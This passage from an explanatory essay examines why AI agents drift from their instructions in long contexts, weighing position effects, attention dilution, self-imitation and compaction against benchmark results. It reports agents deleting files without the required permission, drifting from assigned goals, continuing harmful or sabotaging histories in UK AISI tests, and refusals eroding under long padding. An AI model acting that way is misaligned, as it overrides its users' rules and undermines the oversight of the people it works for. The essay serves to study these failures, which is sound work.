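In another test, they replaced natural language with up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked the model to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly wherever the pair appeared, but the accuracy of the longer-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at the worst position. When the team put the request before the pairs as well as after them, the same GPT model got every answer right. If the request comes only at the end, causal masking prevents the model from using it while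 processing the pairs.

A system prompt already has this advantage, since the office assistant reads "ask before deleting" before any tool results. But repeating the question before the Wikipedia paragraphs hardly changed the results, so the advantage may be small when the task requires more than matching identical strings.

### Harder tests

Models could soon handle much longer texts, and the usual check was the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one odd sentence in a long document and asks about it. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, showed that a good score on this test proves little. They gave 17 models 13 tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some tasks hid several needles or surrounded the right one with lookalikes. Another gave a variable a value, set other variables equal to it at scattered points in the text, and asked for every variable that ended up with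 that value.

Nearly all the models found a single needle almost perfectly, and all were advertised as having context windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Hsieh and colleagues set a modest standard, the average score of the small model Llama2-7B on texts of 4,000 tokens. Yet only half the models still met it at 32,000 tokens.

In one of the tasks, several needles give different values for the same key, and the model must return all of them. The Halden problem is similar, but the office assistant would have to find both of Mara's messages about Halden and then obey only the later one.

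Most needle tests also make the search easier by using the same words in the question and the needle. NoLiMa (short for "no literal matching") avoids this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. NoLiMa is closer to the office assistant's situation, because nothing in a failed upload repeats the words of the rule about deleting.

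Small models can score much lower as the context grows. In tests from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on one task fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task, their scores fell less over the same range, from 86.4% to 77.0% and from 85.2% to 75.4% respectively.

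Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, such as which city the Semper Opera House is in. That may explain why scores are low even in short texts, but not why they drop further as the text gets longer, since a model's outside knowledge is the same at 32,000 tokens as at 4,000.

Chroma, a retrieval software company, tested 18 models, including the leading models of mid-2025. It wrote eight needles for each question, ranging from close paraphrases of the question to sentences only loosely related to it, and placed them at eleven positions in texts of eight different lengths. The models did well on short texts, even with the loosely related needles. As the text grew, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for those needles. But Chroma found no notable difference between the eleven positions.

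This counts against the position account, because the test varied length and position separately and only length mattered. Another result from the same team does show an effect of position. Models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, and they were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning. However, to reproduce a different word at place 9,000, a model must first write exactly 8,999 other words, so this isn't a pure test of how well it can use the end of its input.

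Other results differ on which position is weak. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text. On long inputs, they often did better when a fact was in the middle than at the very start. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) reports that, in texts of up to 15,000 words, models such as Llama-3.1-70B found a needle whether it was at the start, middle or end.

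Training can also change the profile. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the dip to training that never teaches a model that any position may hold crucial information. Its remedy was training Mistral-7B on texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with questions whose answers depended on short segments of about 128 tokens. The resulting model largely overcame the loss in the middle. This result fits what Salvatore and colleagues found when they trained small models on different memory tasks.

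### What the 2026 scores leave of the dip

The most widely quoted long-context test of 2026 is multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes several very similar requests, then must reproduce the answer to one of them, for example the third. The eight-needle version has eight such requests, so finding a passage on the right subject isn't enough.

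Scores on it rose quickly within the year. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared the leading models in March, and CodingFleet, a website for programmers, later added the next generation. AnotherWrapper has a leaderboard from September, *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)*, and the software developer Simon Willison gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Length in tokens | Score | Source |
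|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 million | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 256,000 to 512,000 | 98.5% | AnotherWrapper |
| GPT-6 Astra | 256,000 to 512,000 | 100% | Willison |
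| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | Willison |

Small differences between these rows mean little, though large ones are harder to dismiss. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had reported results from different versions of MRCR, one of which outsiders couldn't obtain. Newer models don't always score higher, and Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor, which CodingFleet describes as a deliberate trade-off for honesty.

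These averages don't show how a model did at each position, but an average of 100% rules out a dip anywhere, and one of 96.3% limits how deep a dip could be. If the passages to be found were spread evenly and every lost point came from the middle third of the text, GPT-6 Astra would still score about 89% there. For this model and this kind of test, the dip that Liu and colleagues found at 3,000 tokens has disappeared at a hundred times that length. The office assistant's transcript at step 200 is 162,000 tokens long, which is shorter than either range. If asked what Mara had first said about Halden and what she had said later, GPT-6 Astra would very probably quote both messages correctly.

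The evidence is less settled for tasks that require a model to work with what it finds. GraphWalks gives the model a list of links between nodes in a network and asks it, for example, to search outward from one node step by step. According to Agentpedia, which reports figures from Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on this search at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Chroma notes that longer versions of GraphWalks also contain a larger network, so the task gets harder as well as longer. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, Opper, a company that resells access to models, lists a score of 81% for the model on long-context reasoning. None of these figures separates results for the middle of the input from results for the ends, so performance could still dip in the middle without the scores showing it.

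### Two versions that disagree about the system prompt

A needle test ends with a question about the needle, but the office assistant has to apply its deletion rule without being asked about it. A model can therefore pass every needle test and still break the rule. But a model that can't find a rule even when asked about it is unlikely to follow it reliably.

Defenders of the position account can reasonably say that it is harder for a model to use a passage when no question points to it, so a weakness too small to show with such a question may show without one. NoLiMa and Chroma's tests with loosely related needles give this some support, since models did worse, and declined faster as the context grew, when the cue was weaker. But that decline came with length, and it isn't obvious that length and position are the same explanation.

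They are not, and people who say that an agent "lost" its system prompt often mix up two claims. According to the U-shaped curve, text is strong at both ends of the transcript and weak between them. Attention dilution is a matter of quantity: the instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention as more text competes with it, wherever it stands. In their pure forms, the two make different predictions:

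| Situation | U-shaped curve | Attention dilution |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the system prompt, as the transcript grows | Keeps its force, because it is still at the start | Fades with every step |
| A rule that the user gives halfway through | Strong when it arrives, weak once it is in the middle | Starts weaker, because the transcript is already long, and fades further |
| The same rule, moved from the start to the middle of a transcript of fixed length | Loses force | No change |
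| A second copy of the rule | Helps most at the end | Helps equally anywhere |
| Mara's ban on Halden and her later permission, at step 200 | The ban is stronger | Neither gains from its place |

If the U-shaped curve holds, "ask before deleting" is in one of the best positions in the transcript. The curve predicts that agents should remember their system prompts, even though it is the one people most often cite to explain why agents forget them. It would instead explain why an assistant keeps its original rules but loses what Mara told it along the way.

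So the position account must explain the forty renderings by dilution or by a preference for recent text, which *HELMET* found at long lengths. Both predict that the system prompt fades, but they differ in two cases. In the Halden case, a recency preference favours Mara's permission over the ban. It also predicts that a second copy of a rule should help most near the end of the transcript.

### The arithmetic of dilution

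Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind described dilution in May 2025, according to The Decoder, a news site. The attention formula can be used to calculate how much attention an instruction loses to dilution.

Take an instruction of *m* tokens whose scores in one attention head are all higher than those of the other *n* tokens by an advantage *a*. The instruction's share of that head's attention is

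$$\text{share} = \frac{m e^{a}}{m e^{a} + n}$$

With 50 instruction tokens and an advantage of 5, the numerator is 50 × 148.4, or about 7,420. With 2,000 other tokens, the instruction gets 7,420/9,420 of the attention, or 79%. With 100,000, it gets 7,420/107,420, or 7%. Its share falls even though the instruction is the same and no position is better or worse than any other.

To keep the share constant, $e^{a}$ has to grow in proportion to *n*. A transcript 50 times as long therefore needs an advantage that is larger by ln 50, or about 3.9:

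| Other tokens | Share with an advantage of 5 | Advantage needed to keep 79% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 79% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 43% | 6.6 |
| 100,000 | 7% | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 11.2 |

The middle column supports dilution, because the share of attention collapses if the advantage stays fixed. The right-hand column starts to count against it, because the advantage needed to prevent this collapse rises slowly, by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. GPT-6 Astra's results on MRCR suggest that some models have learned to raise their attention scores in this way, at least for passages that a question points to.

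The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that all the other text scores equally low. Suppose the transcript contains 2,000 neutral tokens plus 500 that score as high as the instruction, perhaps because they are about the same subject. Those 500 tokens reduce the instruction's share from 79% to 9%, nearly as much as adding 98,000 neutral ones would. For the Halden ban, the assistant's many notes about passing over Halden's letters may matter far more than the bulk of the transcript.

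Chroma's results support the same conclusion. Its team added sentences that resembled the needle but didn't answer the question, including advice the speaker had since given up. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the loss grew as the text got longer.

Even a correct figure for the instruction's share of attention would describe only one head at one step. An instruction that receives almost no attention in most heads can still receive most of the attention in a head that has learned to attend to it, and an average over heads would hide this.

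A token's influence also depends on more than its attention weight. An attention head multiplies each weight by the information it takes from that token, so a small weight on a token with a lot to contribute can matter more than a large weight on one with little. Attention sinks are the extreme case, since they receive large weights but contribute very little. An instruction can also affect the current step without receiving any direct attention there. The office assistant had already read the deletion rule when it wrote its plan in step 4, so later steps that read the plan also take in any effect the rule had on it.

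### Eight rounds of conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tried to connect dilution to behaviour. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French," and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and checked the answer with a short program, such as one that estimates the probability that the text is French. They wrote 100 system prompts in five categories, including output formats, facts to remember and characters to play, and averaged the results over 200 conversations.

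LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed its own prompt more consistently, but its adherence still fell by about 10%.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to the system prompt while writing its replies. The share fell over the conversation, as dilution predicts, but it stayed almost flat within each reply and dropped sharply between replies, after the other chatbot had spoken. If every new token diluted attention equally, the share would also decline steadily within each reply. A 300-token reply added to a 1,000-token conversation would lower a small share by nearly a quarter.

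Li and colleagues explain this with an idealised model of a transformer. Text that the model writes itself stays in the same narrow region of its internal space as the prompt, so it doesn't compete much with the prompt. Text from outside can lie anywhere in that space, so it widens the region. The proof leaves out parts of a real transformer, and its simplest version treats the user's words as random directions, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Still, if the measured pattern carries over to agents, tool results would weaken a system prompt more than the same number of tokens of the agent's own reasoning.

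The link between attention and behaviour is weaker than the term "attention decay" suggests. The published attention curves come from one head in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations, while the main behavioural results come from a model ten times as large. Li and colleagues say they show only that attention to the system prompt and adherence to it decline together. They also found that artificially raising attention to the system prompt made the chatbot follow it better. This makes a causal role more plausible, although raising attention could help whatever had weakened the instruction.

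The short length of the transcripts is another problem. Llama-2 models handle at most 4,096 tokens, so all this drift occurred in transcripts shorter than the office assistant's after three steps. In the worked example, going from 2,000 to 4,000 other tokens lowers the instruction's share from 79% to 65%. Such mild dilution hardly seems enough to make the model markedly less obedient, and it doesn't explain why the model would adopt its partner's instructions. Copying the partner's style would explain both.

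Newer models don't all drift. Gemma 4 31B always obeyed the prohibition that Qwen 3.5 397B obeyed less and less over 25 turns. In both models, more text competes with the rule as the transcript grows, so either Gemma's attention scores for the rule rise enough to compensate, or the rule's share of attention doesn't determine whether a model obeys it. Li and colleagues also compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, which developers had trained further on human feedback. The chat version gave the system prompt more attention, though the prompt's share still declined.

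### Padding in front of a task and behind it

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in agents with tools. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, along with harmless counterparts. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, either between the system prompt and the task description or after the description.

This comparison keeps the total length fixed and puts the padding either before the task, which leaves the task at the end, next to the agent's own steps, or after it, which leaves the task near the start, far from where the agent has to act on it. If dilution were the only cause, the position would make no difference, and under the U-shaped curve both positions should be good. For both models tested, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks declined faster when the task was near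 the start.

This is the section's best evidence that an instruction's position affects how an agent carries it out, and it shows a recency effect. But when the task comes first, the agent reads up to 200,000 random tokens immediately before it starts work, so it may be reacting to those tokens as well as failing to attend to the earlier task. The system prompt also stayed at the start in both arrangements, so the comparison doesn't show whether moving a standing rule would help.

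The type of padding also affected performance. GPT-4.1-nano did best with unrelated fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles on the task's subject, then random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks that it had been told to ignore. The number of tokens can't explain that order. Competing instructions did the most harm, as we'd expect from the example with 500 high-scoring tokens. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order, and its results with all four types converged beyond 50,000 tokens.

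Hadeliya and colleagues also measured how often the agents refused the harmful tasks. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell. Its final rate was about 10% according to the abstract, but according to the results section the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding it could take. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was fairly stable until the padding approached the limit of its context window, then jumped.

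Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the context grew, but this doesn't necessarily mean a safety rule was wearing off, because the model was getting worse at everything. Its score on the harmless tasks dropped steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, and it also got less far with the harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. More worryingly, some refusals came only after the agent had already used a tool, and for Grok 4 Fast in particular, the proportion of these late refusals rose with length.

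The change in refusals is also hard to attribute to the position of an instruction. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model can refuse without an instruction in the transcript. A model may recognise a harmful request less well when it is far back in the transcript. But the disposition to refuse is in the model's weights, where added text can't push it further back, and it still shifted substantially in two of the four models.

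## The imitation account: the agent continues its own pattern

The chatbots that Li and colleagues studied seem to have copied their partner's behaviour. On the imitation account, an agent copies its own behaviour in the same way. Its transcript serves as a set of examples, so the more often it has acted in one way, the more likely it is to do so again, regardless of the system prompt.

A toy calculation shows how this differs from dilution, because the result depends on what the assistant did earlier and not on the length of the transcript. Suppose the rule "ask before deleting" makes the office assistant 20 times as likely to ask as not to ask, and each earlier deletion multiplies those odds by 1.5 if the assistant asked or divides them by 1.5 if it didn't. After eight deletions without asking, the odds are 20/1.5⁸, or about 0.8, so the assistant is slightly more likely not to ask. After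 eight deletions where it asked, the odds in favour of asking are more than 500 to 1.

### From repeated tokens to repeated actions

A person who recalls a word often goes on to recall the word that came after it. This effect, called contiguity, suggests how an agent might come to repeat its own actions. A situation that resembles an earlier one would cue the action the agent took then. If an upload failed at step 40 and the office assistant made room by deleting temporary files, a failed upload at step 200 would prompt it to delete files again.

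Bajaj and colleagues showed experimentally that disabling induction heads weakens the copying of single tokens. But they also note that learning from examples draws on other mechanisms, such as a compact internal representation of the task the examples share. Deletions of two different files may share few tokens, so a habit like "delete without asking" would probably depend on more than token copying.

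*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested an intermediate case, the repetition of a whole tool call. It used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and examined them just after a tool call had failed. Harnesses normally add the failed call and its error message to the transcript so that the model can correct itself, but in this test doing so made the models more likely to repeat the call. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

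To find out why, Gumaan also measured the call's probability, *p*, after a neutral reply that revealed neither success nor failure. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{failed}}}{p_{\text{before}}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{neutral}}}{p_{\text{before}}}}_{\text{the call is in the transcript}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{failed}}}{p_{\text{neutral}}}}_{\text{the reply reports a failure}}$$

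The first part accounted for 83% of the change, and telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. But the copying effect was weaker in the larger models, so it may be much weaker in models hundreds of times their size.

Something similar seems to happen at the scale of whole replies. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that when a model writes, say, the tenth token of a reply, it attends disproportionately to tokens around the tenth place in its earlier replies. Attention to those replies grew as the transcript got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. When the harness periodically cleared all but the latest round of the history, Qwen3-8B's average score on eight agent tasks rose from 54.4 to 68.9. That fits the imitation account, but clearing the history also shortens the transcript, so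 the dilution account predicts an improvement too.

Some agents store finished tasks and look up the most similar ones when a new task arrives. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, which queried health records, planned a car's path and classified network attacks. The more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The contiguity link predicts this correlation, but similar tasks usually have similar right answers, so some of it would appear even if the agent ignored its records.

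Induction heads copy single tokens, and very small models repeat whole calls largely because the text of the call is in their context. It is a guess, based on resemblance, that large models pick up ways of acting through the same mechanism. None of these researchers disabled induction heads in a working agent to see whether it stopped repeating itself.

### Taking over another agent's portfolio

Experimenters can test for the behaviour without knowing the mechanism, by giving an agent a history that it shouldn't continue. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) did this in a stock-trading simulation. Goal drift means that an agent departs over time from the goal its system prompt set. Earlier research with the same simulation had pointed to pattern-matching as a main cause.

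The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt tells it to maximise profits and ignore carbon emissions, or the reverse, and the simulation makes the two goals incompatible. At the start of each quarter, the agent receives a budget, a list of stocks and accurate growth forecasts, and it can look up each company's emissions. News reports and messages from stakeholders press it toward the other goal. An agent with the profit goal might receive a letter about contaminated groundwater near the fund's facilities.

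The drift score at step *t* compares the money in stocks that serve the system prompt's goal with the money in stocks that serve the other one:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

With $7 million in the right stocks and $3 million in the wrong ones, the fraction is 0.4 and the score is 0.3. If the agent has invested its whole budget, the score is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Old investments count until the agent sells them.

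Under this ordinary pressure, the newer models hardly drifted. Over 30 steps with the profit goal, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and both the standard and thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations. (A thinking version writes out its reasoning before it answers.)

Menon and colleagues then took the transcript of one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the other models continue it for ten steps. The system prompt still set the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, generally moved even more money into the wrong stocks. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

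In a variant with two phases, the system prompt instructed the agent to minimise emissions until the fund reached a target, then switch to profits. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten steps of the second before another model took over. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini consistently reduced the drift score to zero within ten steps. When it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. This fits the imitation account, since the longer phase left more examples of the old behaviour in the transcript. But it also made the transcript longer, so the comparison can't separate imitation from dilution.

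In the two-phase runs, most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini put each new budget into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks it had bought. Qwen3-235B also kept stocks it had bought itself. In a two-phase run where it did all the trading, it identified two poor performers as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count keeping old stocks as drift because the system prompt requires the agent to use the entire budget, including old investments. This is a fair measure of obedience but weaker evidence for imitation, because the models changed what they bought and failed only to sell what was already in the portfolio.

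### A new goal above an old history

The goal-reversal test avoids the problem of another model's history because each model continues from its own. Each model traded for 15 steps with the profit goal. The experimenters then edited the system prompt to set the emissions goal, without announcing the change, and the model continued for ten more steps. They counted a model as having switched if its drift from the profit goal averaged above 0.8 over those ten steps.

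Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and the thinking version of Claude usually did. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

Position explains this result poorly. The new goal was in the system prompt, where the same two models had followed the original goal for 30 steps under pressure. This time the transcript was only half as long when the goal changed. The main difference was that the model's own actions over the previous 15 steps now contradicted the prompt. The pressure had also changed, since messages in the second phase pushed the agent toward profits, and this may have added to the effect of imitation.

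Another possibility is that some models give the system prompt little authority. To test this, Menon and colleagues set the profit goal in the system prompt and followed it immediately with a user message that set the emissions goal, with no other pressure. They counted the runs in which average drift from the system goal stayed below 0.2 over ten steps. If weak authority caused drift, the models that followed the system prompt in this test should also have resisted a bad history.

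| Model | Continuing GPT-4o-mini's drifted run | Goal reversal | System prompt against user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the system goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal | Next best at following the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
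| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adopted some drift | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Usually switched | Followed the system prompt more often than the standard version |

The results match poorly. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt when a user openly contradicted it, but followed the conversation history when the history contradicted the prompt without saying so. Gemini did nearly the opposite in the reversal test.

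Menon and colleagues also built a second setting, a hospital emergency room. The system prompt tells the agent to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while reports of deaths and complaints pressure it to put the sickest first. Drift here is the share of possible misorderings that the queue contains. Inherited drift was much weaker. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably, and in the two-phase version, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. The models' own values could also matter, since many people would consider drift toward treating the sickest first an improvement.

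The samples are small, with ten random seeds per stock-trading experiment and five in the emergency-room setting. All the models that continued the pressured stock-trading run started from the same GPT-4o-mini transcript, so the ten seeds don't show how much the result depends on that transcript. The experiments ended in February 2026, and developers have since released several stronger generations of models.

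### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent might also imitate its own errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The experimenters rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

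Each answer was scored only on the latest addition. If the total in the transcript was 37 when it should have been 40, and the next number was 5, then 42 counted as correct, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Even so, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the proportion of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Length can't explain the drop, because the histories being compared had the same number of turns.

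*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports the same tendency in ordinary question answering. Accuracy fell by 10 to 42% when the context contained one earlier mistake, and by 24 to 62% when it contained five. The experimenters picked the mistakes at random from the multiple-choice options, so models were affected even by answers they might never have given.

Sinha and colleagues also found that thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of wrong answers as after one full of correct answers. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and the harness had removed the reasoning from previous turns, so each turn was close to a fresh start. Training that rewards success could also make a model less likely to continue whatever text it is given. Asking models to check their earlier work was much less effective than thinking.

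But reasoning doesn't always prevent this. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to verify each one, and asked for a new solution. Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. The table shows the results for the harder problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

| Model | No earlier solution | One incorrect solution |
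|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models had small losses on this set and none on some other competitions. The set had only 13 problems, so a difference of a few points means little. In a number puzzle, the open models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong solutions than their from-scratch solutions were. Labelling the earlier solution as incorrect generally didn't remove the effect. The models copied an approach rather than particular words, so this is more relevant evidence for the imitation account than Gumaan's repeated calls are. However, the wrong solutions mostly came from other models, and each model read them as material to check, not as its own past behaviour.

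Reasoning seems to let a model avoid this effect when it can solve each step afresh, as in the running total. An agent usually can't do that, because it needs its history to know which files it has moved or which stocks it owns. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled the effect they describe. These are rough estimates, because an agent may repeat a failed action only because it hasn't found a better one.

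### How newer models treat a bad history

Some recent models almost never follow a harmful precedent. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) described three harmful past decisions to 17 models and had them choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. With a neutral system prompt and reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe option in 100 scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 48% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76%, although Gemini's rate fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order. There was no matching test of harmless histories under the neutral prompt, so it is hard to say how much of the unsafe behaviour the history caused. When an added instruction favoured precedent, most of the flagship models followed harmful histories, but they were then obeying the prompt as well as imitating the past.

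UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tests models in a situation closer to an agent's. The institute had a separate model write histories in which an agent begins to sabotage a research task, then had Anthropic's models continue them. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. Such tests may underestimate how strongly an agent's real history influences it, because models sometimes notice that earlier turns aren't their own and go back to their usual behaviour (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*).

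Another recent experiment suggests that strong models use their history for more than copying. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In one version, the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid. The share of the next targets that the models got right fell from 50% to 44%, whereas it should have risen if the models were copying the values they saw. A truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without useful content.

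The models may have taken the rewritten entry as a sign that this part of the work was finished, though Pakhomov and colleagues leave other explanations open. If so, an agent that continues a pattern could be drawing a conclusion from it. Suppose the office assistant has deleted thirty files without asking and Mara has never objected. It might infer that she doesn't mind. Copying and inference both predict that it will delete the next file without asking, but their predictions differ if Mara mentions that she hasn't looked at the drive for weeks. Her silence is then no longer evidence of consent, so an agent that had inferred her consent should start asking, while one that merely copied itself should keep deleting without asking.

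### Good habits persist too

Imitation should preserve good behaviour as readily as bad. An agent that starts by following its system prompt fills its transcript with examples of doing so, so the imitation account seems to predict stability at least as often as drift.

There is good evidence for this. The large models in the running-total experiment stayed almost perfect when their history was correct, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct earlier solutions generally helped. Xiong and colleagues tested a driving agent that succeeded 40.5% of the time with a fixed set of stored examples. Its success rate fell to 32.5% when it stored everything it did, and rose to 50.9% when it stored only runs that matched the right answer closely enough.

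Recovering from mistakes may also be a habit. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some types of error may be easier to recover from, which would produce the same pattern without imitation.

Defenders of the imitation account can accept all this, because imitation explains why a departure from instructions lasts and spreads, not why it first happens. The first departure can come from pressure from users, an unusual situation, a handover from a weaker model or chance. An agent that asks before 99% of deletions still has a 26% chance of deleting without asking at least once in thirty deletions. In the toy calculation, one such lapse after 29 good examples hardly matters, but several at the beginning could affect how the agent behaves for the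 whole run.

The imitation account predicts that some similar runs will settle into obedience and others into disobedience, whereas dilution alone predicts a similar decline in all of them. The results of Menon and colleagues partly fit the imitation account. Most models varied a great deal from run to run after they took over the drifted transcript, and in the reversal test they nearly always pursued one goal or the other rather than a mixture. But a model that chose its goal once, at the start of the new phase, and stuck to it would produce the same all-or-nothing result.

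The imitation account has more trouble explaining why the assistant deleted the forty renderings without asking Mara. If it had always asked her before earlier deletions, the lapse needs another explanation. But if nothing had needed deleting before step 200, the transcript contains no examples of asking, only 199 steps of moving files and writing letters without asking anyone. An agent adds an example to the transcript each time it obeys an instruction to do something, but obeying a prohibition often leaves no trace. That could be one reason prohibitions fade while positive instructions last, the contrast in the title of *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*.

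Imitation explains the Halden case more easily. The assistant was right to skip Halden's letters until Mara lifted the ban after step 120. Each skipped letter then became an example of the wrong thing to do, just as 15 steps of profit-seeking did when the experimenters changed the system prompt. If imitation is responsible, an assistant that had skipped thirty letters before Mara's message should be less likely to start answering them than one that had skipped a single letter, even if both transcripts are the same length.

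## The deletion account: the instruction was removed before the model read it

If compaction has removed a rule from the transcript, the model can't attend to it or weigh it against an old habit. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that discarded information no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session. An agent can sometimes recover it from files, but few people save passing instructions there. The deletion account is easier to test than the others because an experimenter can take a rule out of a summary, put it back, and compare what the agent does.

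### How a summary loses a rule

In Salle and colleagues' OpenCode runs, the harness checked the token count after each agent turn. When the count reached a set budget, the harness added a message asking the model to summarise its work. The model then read the transcript one last time, with that request at the end. At the next compaction, it summarised a text that began with the previous summary, so it couldn't restore a rule that summary had left out.

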